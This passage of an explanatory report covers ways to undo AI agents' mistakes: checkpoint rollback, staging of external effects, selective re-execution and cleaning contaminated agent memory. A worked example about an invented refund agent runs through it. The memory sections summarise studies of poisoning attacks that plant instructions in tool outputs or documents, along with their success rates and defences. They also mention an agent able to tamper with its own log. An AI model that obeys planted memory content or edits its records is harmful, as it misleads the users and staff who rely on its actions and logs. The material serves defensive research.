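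One test task shows why going back to just before a mistake can work better than continuing or starting again. The agent had to repair a software library and create a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. After completing the repair, it ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on made new broken files that didn't match the originals. One that restarted got the originals back but lost its repair, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repair and used the right setting.

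Zhuang and colleagues ran these methods on 82 long engineering tasks. The table shows the average share of tasks completed over three runs.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Removing one part at a time from AgentRewind showed that an incomplete rollback can be worse than none. When AgentRewind restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 62.2% when it continued without a rollback. The agent's context described files that no longer existed in that form. When AgentRewind restored both but left out the note, GPT-5.4 completed 51.2%, probably because it repeated its mistakes.

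These results depend on feedback that many agents don't get. After each failed submission, the agent received feedback on which requirement it had missed. Nobody told the invented refund agent that it was overpaying, so it would have had no reason to go back. The same researchers also designed the 82 tasks, and on an existing benchmark the improvement over continuing was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The runs had no limit on time or computing, so the success rates don't show how much of either the extra attempts used.

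AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. If the agent sends an email and then rewinds to a point before sending it, the email remains sent, and the agent may send it again, as in the earlier cases of duplicates after a restore. The note could warn the agent against this, but that is weaker protection than an idempotency key.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, try to rely less on the agent's own judgment. In their system a second model reviews the work at intervals, even if the agent hasn't asked for help. If ρ is the reviewer's rating of urgency, from 0 to 1, the number of steps until the next review is

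*L* = *L*min + (1 − ρ)(*L*max − *L*min).

If the limits are 5 and 25 steps, for example, an urgency of 0.75 would put the next review after 10 steps. If the reviewer decides to roll back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.

The system also separates lessons that remain true from facts that the rollback has made false. If an agent created a settings file during a failed attempt, "the server needs a settings file" is still true after the rollback, but "the settings file is ready" is not. Yu and colleagues report average success rates up to 6.57 percentage points higher than those of other methods.

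### How the designs compare

| System | What it can restore | What it needs from outside services | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Files; it can also cancel effects it hasn't released | Nothing before release | Released effects, tools it can't observe, and harm its rules don't cover |
| Atomix | Files and bookings; it can also cancel effects it hasn't released | A way to cancel each effect it doesn't hold back | Released effects and tools with wrong labels |
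| Planarian | Files, running programs and database rows | An SQL database, or a service that can restore its own earlier versions | Anything other people or programs did because of a change |
| STRATUS | The state before a repair | A way to reverse each repair | Damage that doesn't raise its measure of severity |
| AgentRewind | The agent's context and workspace files | Nothing | All external effects and running programs |

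None of these systems can take back a sent email. Cordon and Atomix can delay sending an email, Planarian would block it, and AgentRewind does not undo the sending.

### Does staging delay work too much?

For tasks that take less than a minute, the delay from staging may not matter much. But the extra six seconds in Cordon's tests came from a fixed approval policy, and a human approver might take minutes or be asleep. Holding an urgent message can also do harm. If an agent discovers that a server is failing, the engineers need the warning before the agent finishes its report.

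A company could let such warnings through immediately if it decided beforehand which messages qualify. It could also divide a long task into shorter transactions. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that each transaction cover one phase of an agent's work, not a whole workflow. This releases the agent's effects sooner, but a later phase can no longer cancel effects that an earlier phase released.

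A more basic problem, which also limits Gray's rule for real actions, is that an agent may need a real reply before it can continue. Atomix's message that an email is queued is usually enough, because the agent rarely needs anything back from an email. It isn't enough if the agent has to give a customer the reference number of a payment that the bank hasn't yet received. The agent could also wrongly tell the customer that a queued payment has gone through.

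Atomix avoids this problem for bookings by making them immediately and cancelling them if the task fails. The agent gets a real confirmation, but the hotel also sees the booking and may turn away another guest or charge a cancellation fee. If nobody can reliably recover a payment, the company has to either release it before the rest of the task is complete or leave it until last, as in a saga.

### Who writes and tests the compensations?

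Like POLAR, Atomix needs someone to describe each tool in advance. The prototype has 20 such descriptions, averaging about 17 lines of code. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the effects of mistakes in these descriptions in sets of 200 trials. They found 66 conflicting changes when a description listed too few of the resources a tool affects. Wrong labels let through 17 irreversible effects, and missing compensations left 35 effects in place.

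Planarian reduces this work for databases, because its proxy can automatically generate the reversal of a supported SQL statement. Services such as airlines and banks have their own cancellation rules, which somebody still has to write into code and update when the rules change. A developer can test a compensation by making a booking on a test account, cancelling it and comparing the account before and after. But the test may not reveal that the real airline charges a fee or refuses cancellations on the day of travel.

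Because compensations can fail, the system also has to report those failures accurately. In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at random. Atomix correctly identified which of 600 transactions had left effects behind. With that feature switched off, it wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean. Staff who trusted those reports would have had no reason to look for the remaining bookings or charges.

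### What could these systems do for the refund agent?

Staging would have prevented the 60 overpayments only if the shop had also supplied a rule that caught them. Atomix doesn't judge whether an action is correct. It committed all 22 invalid actions that Mohammadi and colleagues gave it, but none after they added a check for the error. A rule that compares each refund with the price of the order wouldn't need staging, because the shop's payment system could apply it directly. Staging is useful when the evidence of an error is spread across a task, for example when the agent arranges a free replacement and then also refunds the full price.

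Cordon and Atomix would have released the refunds and emails long before 15:00, because each transaction would have ended with its own task. Planarian reverses every call made after a checkpoint, so using it to return the database to 09:00 would lose the same correct entries as restoring the snapshot. To remove only the errors, the shop would need to know which later work depended on them.

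## How can an agent's errors be removed without losing the good work done since?

A recovery point objective (RPO) depends on the newest backup being worth restoring. By the time staff find the refund agent's fault, the newest backup contains it, as with the garbled invoices. The shop then has to go back to the last trustworthy point, the latest moment at which it knows the state was free of the fault. Everything recorded since then is in doubt, although most of it may be correct.

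### What restoring the 09:00 snapshot would cost

The refund agent's first overpayment came just after the 09:00 snapshot, so the last trustworthy point is 09:00. If an agent completes *r* tasks an hour, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the detection delay is *D* hours, restoring the state from just before the fault removes

*r* × *D* × (1 − *e*) = 100 × 6 × 0.9 = 540

correct records. The time between backups doesn't appear in this formula. If the shop made a snapshot every minute, it could meet a much stricter RPO and would still lose the same 540 records. Only finding the fault sooner would reduce the loss, which is a reason to set a limit on detection delay as well.

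The restore could also cost more than the fault did. Suppose the 600 correct refunds were $25 each, or $15,000 in total, and the 60 mistaken ones were $40 each, or $2,400. If the restored agent, with its fault fixed, paid the correct refunds again, the shop's loss would grow from $2,400 to $17,400. Idempotency keys would prevent the duplicate payments, but staff would still have to rebuild 600 records from the bank's statements.

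The shop also learns only in hindsight that 09:00 was safe. At 15:00, staff know that some refunds are wrong but not when the errors began. If somebody last checked the refunds the evening before, that is the latest point staff can trust until they investigate.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server that an administrator could return to an earlier state without losing the mail that had arrived since. They had outlined the method a year earlier in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*. If an administrator sets up a spam filter badly and the server starts discarding good mail, it works as follows:

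1. During normal operation, a program in front of the server records each request, such as delivering or deleting a message, before the server processes it.
2. *Rewind:* the administrator restores the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
3. *Repair:* the administrator corrects the filter, and can change anything else that needs changing.
4. *Replay:* the software carries out the recorded requests again on the corrected server. Messages that the faulty filter had discarded now reach their inboxes.
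5. The software compares what users saw the first time with what they would see now. If a message has changed or disappeared, it puts an explanation in the user's mailbox.

A point-in-time restore replays a database log that holds the results of each operation, so replaying it past the start of a fault brings the wrong results back. Brown and Patterson instead logged users' requests, which stay valid even if the server handled them wrongly.

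The method's storage needs were manageable, but replay was slow. In tests with 10,000 simulated users, the log grew by about 4.5 gigabytes a day. Replay processed requests only 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived at the busiest time, so replaying six busy hours would take more than four and a half hours.

For the refund agent, the recorded requests would be the customers' messages. Once the shop had corrected the fault, it could replay all 600 in a copy of its systems with payments switched off, then compare the new refund amounts with those it had paid. The 60 that differed would be the overpayments, and the shop would not have to restore the live database.

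### Following the damage

Replaying everything is wasteful if the error affected only a little of the work. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to revert only what an intruder or a careless administrator affected. Taser logs which programs read and write which files. An administrator starts from a suspicious file and traces the log backwards to the source, such as an attacker's connection. The software then traces forwards, marking as tainted any program that reads a tainted file and every file that program writes afterwards. Taser takes earlier versions of the tainted files from a snapshot and reapplies the legitimate changes to them.

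Goel and colleagues compared Taser with snapshots on six invented incidents. Restoring a snapshot from just before each incident would have lost between 633 and 1,877 legitimate changes a day later, and between 2,557 and 5,338 a week later, while Taser lost at most 11.

To achieve this, they had to make Taser ignore some files that many programs share, such as login records. They added some of these exceptions only after a first attempt had marked too much, so an administrator facing a new incident might do worse. Exceptions can also hide damage. When the researchers excluded the password file in one incident, two of the three tracing policies missed pictures that the attacker had stored on a second visit.

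Taser reverts legitimate work that depended on the attack. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, which reruns that work instead. In the paper's main example, an attacker named Eve adds an account for herself to a computer's password file. The administrator later adds an account for Alice, who logs in and works.

1. The administrator identifies Eve's change as the one to undo.
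2. Retro restores the password file from before that change and leaves the change out.
3. It re-runs the command that added Alice, because that command had read and altered the file.
4. Alice's login had also depended on the file, so Retro re-runs the small part of the login program that looks up her entry.
5. The entry is the same as before. Retro therefore stops, and everything Alice did after logging in stands.

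The comparison in the last step avoids most of the repair work. After a real attack that changed a password, Retro had to repair one process and four files. Without such comparisons, it would have had to repair 430 processes and 274 files.

Retro recovered from all ten attacks in the tests. Six of the recoveries needed no help from a person, two needed a confirmation, and two required someone to redo part of the work by hand. Recording the dependencies slowed a conference's paper submission site by 35% and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day. It slowed programs that constantly read and write files by 89% to 127%.

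Taser and Retro can't begin recovery until somebody has found the source of the damage. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes a system, Warp, that removes this requirement in many cases. An administrator supplies a corrected version of the faulty code, and Warp re-runs the past requests that used the old version. Warp rolls back the affected database rows only if a request's result differs from before, and then re-runs whatever had read those rows.

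The table shows four of the tests, on a wiki with 100 simulated users.

| Problem | Page visits re-run | Original processing time | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script in a link | 14 of 1,011 | 180 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Permissions given to the wrong user | 13 of 1,000 | 177 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Victims logged in to the attacker's account | 1,005 of 1,005 | 175 seconds | 1,645 seconds |
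| Victims tricked into clicking on a hidden page | 1,011 of 1,011 | 174 seconds | 1,752 seconds |

When Chandra and colleagues repeated the script attack with 5,000 users, Warp still re-ran only 14 of 50,011 visits. The amount of repair work therefore depends mainly on how far the error spread, and much less on how much other work people have done since. In the last two cases the correction affected every visit, and the repair took about ten times as long as the original work.

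### A dependency graph for the refund agent

Suppose that the refund agent's fault began at 09:00, when it wrote itself a note that late deliveries earn an extra $40. Each arrow below leads from an item to something that used it:

- Wrong note → refund for a late order → email to that customer
- Wrong note → refund for an order that came on time → email to that customer
- Both refunds → forecast of next month's refund costs
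- Both refunds → transcripts → smaller model

A clerk also corrected a customer's address at 11:00. No arrow leads from the note to that change.

| Item | Reachable from the note? | Wrong? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for the late order | Yes | Yes, $65 instead of $25 | Keep the record and add a $40 correction |
| Email about that refund | Yes | Yes | Send a correction |
| Refund and email for the order that came on time | Yes | No | None |
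| Forecast | Yes | Yes, it includes the overpayments | Calculate it again |
| Smaller model | Yes | Possibly | Stop using it until someone has tested or replaced it |
| Clerk's address correction | No | No | None |

Following the arrows marks all 600 refunds, because the agent had the note in its context each time. Comparing each refund with the price of its order reduces the list to 60. The shop could do that with an ordinary database query, without the graph. But it needs the graph to find the forecast and the smaller model, which a check of the refunds would miss.

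### Selective repair for agents

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to an agent's workflow when a user changes the request while the agent is working. If the user of a travel-booking agent lowers the budget, for example, the hotel search has to start again, but a check of the visa rules can stand. REVISE records which pieces of information each step reads. When one of them changes, it finds the steps that read it and everything that depends on them. It stops the affected steps that are running, doesn't start the ones that are waiting, and re-runs the finished ones that the task still needs. All other work continues or stays as it is. REVISE holds back external effects until it has checked them against the latest version of the request.

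In tests on two existing agent frameworks, REVISE made 40.6% to 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart and 31.3% to 43.6% fewer than re-running everything after the earliest affected step. Its final results matched those of a full restart in all 15,939 test runs. Users may notice less of a difference. On one framework, the typical task finished only 5.9% sooner than with the re-run from the earliest affected step, because the steps REVISE saved had often been running in parallel with others.

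The benefit also depends on having work that the change doesn't affect. Qi and colleagues examined 20 revisions from real coding sessions and found only six that seemed to leave a separate branch of work intact. The sample was small and deliberately chosen for variety, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

The refund shop's problem is harder than the one REVISE solves, because nobody tells the shop what changed and the payments have already gone out. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the shop's. Its method starts from a finished task and a list of the faulty notes behind it, then traces the claims, plans and tool calls that used those notes. It keeps an affected step if some unaffected source also supports it, and re-runs only what the final answer needs.

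On 150 test cases, this produced a correct answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. But when the agent reused the repaired state, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. The rule for keeping a step may be too lenient. A plan that sets both a destination and a budget is kept if one good source supports the destination, even if the budget came from a faulty note. Removing the faulty notes raises further problems with the agent's memory.

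All these methods depend on provenance, the record of where each item came from and what later used it. For a refund, a useful record would link the customer's message, the version of the refund instructions, every note in the context, the model's reply, the payment reference and the email. The software has to save these links as the agent works, because staff often can't reconstruct them later from an ordinary log.

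Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, point out that such a record should separate what influenced an action from what justified it. The wrong note influenced the $65 refund but didn't justify it, while the order's price would have justified $25. The shop can use the record of influence to find possible damage, then check what was justified to decide what may stay. Few of the 71 works in their survey describe records that would reveal tampering. Such records matter for repair because an agent that can edit its own log can damage the evidence the shop needs.

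The effect of gaps in the record depends on the system's design. REVISE redoes more work when information is missing, and in all 48 tests without detailed records it did the equivalent of a full restart. A less cautious system leaves errors in place. In a test reported in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), the repair reached only 80% of the outdated items when a quarter of the required sources were left out.

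### Why a cautious trace marks almost everything

Each word a language model produces can depend on everything in its context. If the context contains one wrong note, a cautious trace has to mark as suspect every later output from that context, and then every later context that includes one of those outputs. After a few hours this may be most of the agent's work, and selective repair then saves little compared with a full restart and adds bookkeeping.

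Goel and colleagues ran into the same problem with a web server, a single program that handles requests from many people. When Taser treated each connection separately, it wrongly reverted at most 11 changes in that incident. When it treated the server as one unit that stayed tainted, it wrongly reverted between 125 and 701, depending on the policy and the delay.

An agent's developers can get a similar benefit by starting a fresh context for each customer, so that an error in one conversation doesn't automatically affect the next. That wouldn't have narrowed down the 600 refunds, because the harness put the note into every context. The shop could instead rerun each decision without the note and see whether the amount changes, much as Warp tests corrected code. This takes 600 model calls, which is practical for refunds but may not be for tasks that each took an agent several hours.

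### A second run gives different results

Retro and Warp stop following a chain of dependent steps when rerunning a step gives the same result as before. A language model may word the same email differently each time, so an exact comparison would find a difference and the repair would spread to everything that used the email. The comparison has to cover only the details that matter, such as the recipient and the amount, and someone must choose those details in advance for each kind of action.

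Repair can also change results in ways that matter. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that if a program doesn't always behave the same way, many repaired states are possible, and Warp produces only one of them. To limit this, Warp records values that vary, such as random numbers, and reuses them during repair. A harness could likewise reuse the model's logged replies, but only for steps the error didn't affect.

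If the corrected refund agent gave a different amount in 2% of cases for reasons unrelated to the fault, re-running it on the 540 correct refunds would produce about 11 false alarms alongside the 60 real overpayments. A program that calculates each refund from the order's price would avoid these false alarms. If no such program exists, a person should check the differences before anyone asks a customer to return money.

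Even ordinary software can cause this kind of trouble. When Retro removed Eve's account and re-ran the command that added Alice, the command would have given Alice a different user number because Eve's account no longer affected the choice. All of Alice's later work would then have needed repair, so Kim and colleagues had to add a rule that kept her old number.

### People have already acted on the error

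Replay can correct a record, but it can't change what somebody did after reading the original. If the faulty server had rejected a message and told the sender, Brown and Patterson's software didn't deliver the message during replay, because the sender might already have responded in some other way. To leave time for repairs, the server first sent a provisional notice and typically waited four hours before making the rejection final. If a user had deleted a message whose text changed in the replay, the software cancelled the deletion and told the user, because the user might have decided differently after reading the corrected version.

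Warp similarly leaves the decision to the user when an earlier action no longer makes sense, such as an edit to a page that the attacker had created. This works if such cases are rare and users are willing to help. In the wiki tests, at most three of the 100 users had to make such a decision.

The refund shop has less control over the people its agent misled. A customer may have spent the extra $40. A manager may have read the inflated forecast, cut next month's advertising budget and mentioned the forecast in a phone call. The shop can see from its log that the manager opened the forecast, so it knows whom to tell, but it has no record of the call or of what the person on the other end did next.

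## Can a contaminated agent memory be cleaned?

The refund shop can correct its forecast and write to its customers, but its agent will overpay again if the wrong note stays in its memory. Somebody who knows which note is wrong can easily delete it, but by 15:00 the agent may have repeated the error in other notes, some of which may also contain facts it needs.

Most research on this problem comes from computer security and deals with attackers who plant false content in emails or documents that the agent reads. Honest errors, such as a misread refund policy, can persist and spread in the same way. They may be harder to find, because several cleaning methods rely on clues that planted content leaves but honest errors may not leave.

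### How agents store and retrieve memories

An agent's memory can hold facts ("this customer prefers email"), records of past events, summaries of long conversations, and procedures, such as the steps for handling a damaged parcel. The storage format varies a lot. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MEMSECBENCH*, followed the same household rule through four memory systems:

- The built-in memory of OpenClaw, an agent harness, added it to a text file as a numbered rule.
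- Mem0 saved it in a database row with an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning.
- A version of Mem0 with a graph also linked the row to names and topics found in the rule.
- A-MEM used a language model to write keywords, tags and a description, and saved them with the rule as a note that can link to other notes.

When a new request arrives, the harness usually computes an embedding for it too and looks for entries with similar embeddings. If *a* is the embedding of the request and *b* that of an entry, a common measure of similarity is

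sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The harness puts the best matches, often five or ten, into the model's context.

A high score means that two texts are about the same subject, not that either is true. "Late deliveries earn an extra $40" and "late deliveries earn nothing extra" would both match a question about a late parcel.

### How one wrong note becomes many

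A memory entry can become false without anyone writing a false statement. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a supplier's document contains payment instructions that are valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details but leaves out the date. On 13 July it retrieves them for a new invoice and pays into an obsolete account. The document comes from an attacker, but a genuine notice would cause the same error.

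Many memory systems also periodically merge entries about the same topic. If a correct note is merged with a wrong one, deleting the error means losing or rewriting the rest. Agents also record their own actions. After its first overpayment, the refund agent might save "refunded $65 for a late order, including $40 for the delay", which would look like a precedent when it handles the next late order.

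Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORYDOJO*, measured this kind of spread. They planted one instruction in a tool's output during the first task of a series, then let the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In 93 such series with GPT-5.6 Luna, four of the five memory systems stored some version of the instruction in at least about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts, stored it in 61%.

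The study distinguishes *persistence*, in which the agent retrieves the entries written at the start, from *propagation*, in which it retrieves entries that it wrote or rewrote later. Of the later tasks for which the agent retrieved bad content, 18% to 40% involved at least one propagated entry, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original entries afterwards would have left all the propagated entries in memory.

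The agent didn't always follow the instruction after retrieving it; it did so in 8% to 21% of later tasks. In a separate test where the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations, the agent retrieved the bad content less often with every system tested. Experiments on nearly empty memories may therefore overstate the danger for an agent that has been working for months.

Some errors come from a combination of entries. Suppose the refund agent has saved "customers with late deliveries qualify for a goodwill payment" and "the goodwill payment is $40". Both are true, but the second applies only to furniture. Together they lead the agent to pay $40 for a late book. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes such combinations in its 1,227 test cases, along with entries that have no effect until a particular situation arises. Without defences, ten models gave the false response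 in 55% to 67% of the cases. Checking each entry before storing it stopped many plainly false entries but was much less effective against combinations and dormant entries. A person who reviews a memory one entry at a time would have the same difficulty.

### Deleting by source

If each entry carries a label showing where it came from, the shop can delete everything from a source it no longer trusts. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared this method with others on PurgeBench, a benchmark that adds 30 bad entries to an agent's memory and then runs a cleaning procedure. The entries belong to five classes:

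- *direct*, which are openly false or harmful
- *laundered*, which look like ordinary information
- *entangled*, which sit inside an otherwise true entry from a trusted source
- *dormant*, which do nothing until a certain situation arises
- *procedural*, which change how the agent carries out a task

The score, called recovery completeness (RC), combines three numbers between 0 and 1. Eradication (ER) measures how much of the bad content the procedure removed, utility retention (UR) how much useful memory it kept, and re-emergence resistance (RR) how well it stopped the bad content from returning:

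RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR.

The part in square brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either is low. In an invented example, a procedure removes 18 of the 30 bad entries (ER = 0.6), keeps 90% of the useful memory (UR = 0.9) and has a resistance of 0.8. The harmonic mean is 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72, so the score is 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576. Wiping the whole memory and doing nothing both score 0, because the first keeps nothing useful and the second removes no bad entries.

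Deleting entries that came from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the highest of the seven procedures. Searching the text of entries for signs of an attack scored 0.036. The detectors used for that search look for features such as leaked passwords and typical attack phrases, which a plausible false statement doesn't contain.

Some memory entries are entangled, meaning they mix true and false information. The only automatic methods that removed the false information from these entries also destroyed the true information. For example, if a customer's record reads "prefers email, and always gets $40 for delays" and only the $40 claim is false, deleting the record also loses the email preference. Munirathinam's recovery tool therefore sets aside suspicious-looking entries for a person to review.

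Munirathinam developed both PurgeBench and memorywire, the memory format that provides the winning procedure's source labels, so the benchmark may favour the kind of information that memorywire records. The sample of 30 entries is also small. The score depends on accurate labels too. The refund agent wrote its wrong note after misreading the shop's own policy, so the note would probably count as trusted and survive the cleanup.

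### What source labels cost

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured how well source labels protect an agent and how much they interfere with ordinary work. Six models each handled 60 simulated office-work sessions in which documents contained false payment details and instructions. In one version, the models saw labels marking outside information as untrusted. In another, the software also enforced rules, such as blocking payment to an account known only from an outside document until the user confirmed it.

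Without labels, the planted items later caused wrong actions in 2% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. Showing the labels reduced this to 1% or less for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. With enforcement, the planted items caused wrong actions only when the simulated user approved a false payment detail, which happened in about 5% of cases for Llama.

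The labels also made the damage easier to repair. At the end, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. None of the planted items that the agents had saved remained in memory with labels, but 67% to 93% remained without them, because the agents' notes no longer showed which document they came from.

The cost appeared when no attacker was present. With enforcement, each model handled only 86% of requests correctly without the user's help, compared with 89% to 100% when it had no protection. The figure is the same for all six because 15 of the 105 requests were the first to depend on a genuine fact from an outside document, and each of these required an exchange with the user:

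1 − 15/105 ≈ 86%.

After that exchange, the software stored the fact as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. In a real business, how often the software has to ask would therefore depend mainly on how many outside facts the agent uses, not on how many requests it handles.

Labels without enforcement sometimes lead to more questions for the user. When the software merged a user's answer with an untrusted note, the combined entry became untrusted. Gemini 3.8 Flash then asked for the same detail again, and 80 of its 155 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already told it. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate prevented this.

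Motwani didn't measure how many good memories were lost when documents were withdrawn. The labels covered whole sessions, so a correct supplier address noted in the same session as a false one would have been lost too. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but real users may not.

### Finding the entry that caused the failure

Another approach starts from the agent's mistake. Rerunning a refund without a note known to be wrong shows whether that note changed the amount. The shop can also find an unidentified wrong note by rerunning the refund without each retrieved note in turn until the overpayment stops. This works for both honest and planted errors because it doesn't depend on where the note came from.

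Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, turned this idea into a score. Let *h* be 1 if the agent's answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The influence of entry *m* is

influence(*m*) = *h*(original answer) − *h*(answer without *m*).

If removing the note stops the overpayment, the note's influence score is 1 − 0 = 1. MemAudit also gives each entry a contradiction score, which is high for entries that contradict others on similar subjects. It weights influence at 0.6 and contradiction at 0.4, then deletes the entries with the highest totals.

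Tan and colleagues tested the method on memories in which 15% or 20% of the entries came from an attacker. With the older model GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 70% of the multiple-choice questions and 83.3% of the online shopping tasks before the clean-up, and in none after it. Deleting the same number of entries at random didn't help. When the method used only the influence score, the attack still succeeded in 32% of the questions and 48.3% of the shopping tasks, so the contradictions added useful evidence. For the model DeepSeek, the attack's reported success rate on questions after the clean-up is 10% in one part of the study and 0% in another.

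Tan and colleagues chose a weight of 0.6 for the influence score using the same tasks on which they report their main results, so it could do worse on other tasks. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, the attack on GPT-4o still succeeded in about 30% or more of the tasks.

The method also stopped working when bad entries made up about a quarter of the memory. After the clean-up, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of questions when 25% of the entries were bad, and on 90% when 50% were bad. The bad entries supported one another, so they no longer stood out as contradictions. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory in such cases.

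A measure from Gao and colleagues helps explain the failure. They compare the effects of removing two entries separately and together:

interaction = effect without the first + effect without the second − effect without both.

If the overpayment happens only when both goodwill notes are present, removing either one prevents it, and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If two notes each contain the false $40 rule, removing one changes nothing because the other remains. Testing entries one at a time therefore gives each note an influence of zero, and the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

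Testing groups of notes would find these copies but takes more runs. Ten retrieved notes per overpayment require ten single-note tests and 45 pair tests. For 60 overpayments, that makes 600 single-note tests and 2,700 pair tests, although the shop could start with a few typical cases.

### Weakening entries instead of deleting them

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe DREAM, a method that makes suspicious entries harder to retrieve. Each entry gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the harness ranks it by

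score = *w* × similarity.

Suppose a bad note has a similarity of 0.9 to a request and a good note has 0.6. At full weight, the bad note ranks first. If its weight falls to 0.1, its score drops to 0.09 and the good note moves ahead.

DREAM looks for suspicious entries by adding a little random noise to every embedding. It then measures how much the embedding changes, whether the entry would still rank well in a search, and how much of its meaning seems to remain. Entries that do unusually badly lose weight over repeated rounds, while those that are stable and have been useful regain it.

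On one set of medical-records questions, DREAM cut the success rate of an attack on GPT-5.4 mini from 100% to 2.14%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 70.83% to 85.03%, so the weakening didn't seem to harm useful memories there. But with DREAM, 12% of attempts still succeeded in a different attack on general-knowledge questions, whereas a language model that reviewed the memory stopped them all.

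The approach assumes that only a small share of the entries are bad and that these react differently to noise. Attackers often design an entry so that the agent will retrieve it, which can make its embedding unusual. The refund agent's note is a plain sentence about late deliveries, and Liu and colleagues didn't test honest errors like this. Their formula can also reduce the weight of a correct entry that the agent has rarely found useful, so an instruction for a rare product recall might lose its influence before anyone needs it.

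### Clean-ups that remove good memories

The simplest approach is to ask the agent to clean its own memory. Chen and colleagues tested this in MemSecBench, which has 310 cases and 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The agent first stored bad content during an ordinary task, then received a clean-up request that didn't identify the bad entry. The researchers compared the memory before and after to see whether the bad content was gone and every required good memory was still there.

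On average, the agent later removed the bad content in 86.3% of the cases where it had stored it. But it kept all the required good memories in only 62.5% of cases, and it did both in 56.1%. So in about a third of the successful removals, the agent also lost something it was supposed to keep, which a count of deleted errors alone would not show.

The harness made a large difference. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, agents did both in 93% of cases on the OpenClaw harness but only 24% on Hermes. To judge how well its agent will clean its memory, a company has to test the model, memory system and harness together.

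The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination. A language model judged most of the outcomes, and two people who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with about 91% of them.

### When a revoked entry still steers the agent

Some memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it, so people can later see which entries the system treated as valid at a given time. This helps an investigation, but only if the harness keeps invalid entries away from the agent.

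In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems with pairs of company rules, each made up of an old rule and its replacement. In one pair, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. No attacker was involved. Graphiti returned the revoked rules by default, and Mem0 did so when the researchers switched off its normal filter. Both ranked the revoked rule above its replacement every time. Across nine models, agents followed the revoked rule in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

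Telling the models to ignore outdated rules reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in their context showed which rule was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries before the model saw them reduced it to zero. But the filter works only if revoked entries are marked correctly. When the researchers entered the rule change as ordinary text, three of the systems didn't mark the old rule as revoked in any of the nine scenarios.

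Software that has to guess which of two conflicting rules is current can make an agent less safe. When neither rule had a date, an early version of a filter built by Shen and colleagues withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both rules and reports the conflict.

Even a correct filter can miss records of decisions the agent based on a removed entry. In another test, an agent followed a revoked rule and the researchers saved its decision as a new memory. Other agents then worked on related tasks with the filter on. The filter removed the revoked rule but not the saved decision, and the agents acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of runs. When the researchers instead let Graphiti decide what to save, only 22 of 358 decisions stayed in memory as valid entries, and the unsafe rate was 7.5% to 12.8%.

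The harness can limit the spread of an error by not saving every decision as a memory. It can keep the rest in a log for investigators, where the agent won't retrieve them as precedents.

Copies may also survive outside the memory entries, for example in an old transcript, a cached search result or a separate table of embeddings. If the harness summarises the transcript again, the deleted note can return. Some systems don't offer a reliable way to delete a single entry. Munirathinam found that Cognee, for example, doesn't give outside software the identifier it needs to delete one.

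### Wipe, restore or repair?

Suppose the refund agent's memory held 500 correct notes at 09:00. By 15:00 the agent has added 90 correct notes and ten wrong ones that contain the false $40 rule. The conversation in which the agent misread the policy also produced five of the 90 correct notes. The table uses these invented numbers to compare the shop's options.

| Option | What the shop needs | Correct notes lost | What may go wrong |
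|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | Nothing | 590 | The agent has to learn everything again |
| Restore the 09:00 copy | A copy of the memory, not only of the company database | 90 | The copy may already contain an older error |
| Delete by source | Labels that link all ten notes to that conversation | 5 | Notes without a correct label stay |
| Delete by causal test | Logs and a way to rerun the refunds | Few or none | Repeated notes can hide one another |
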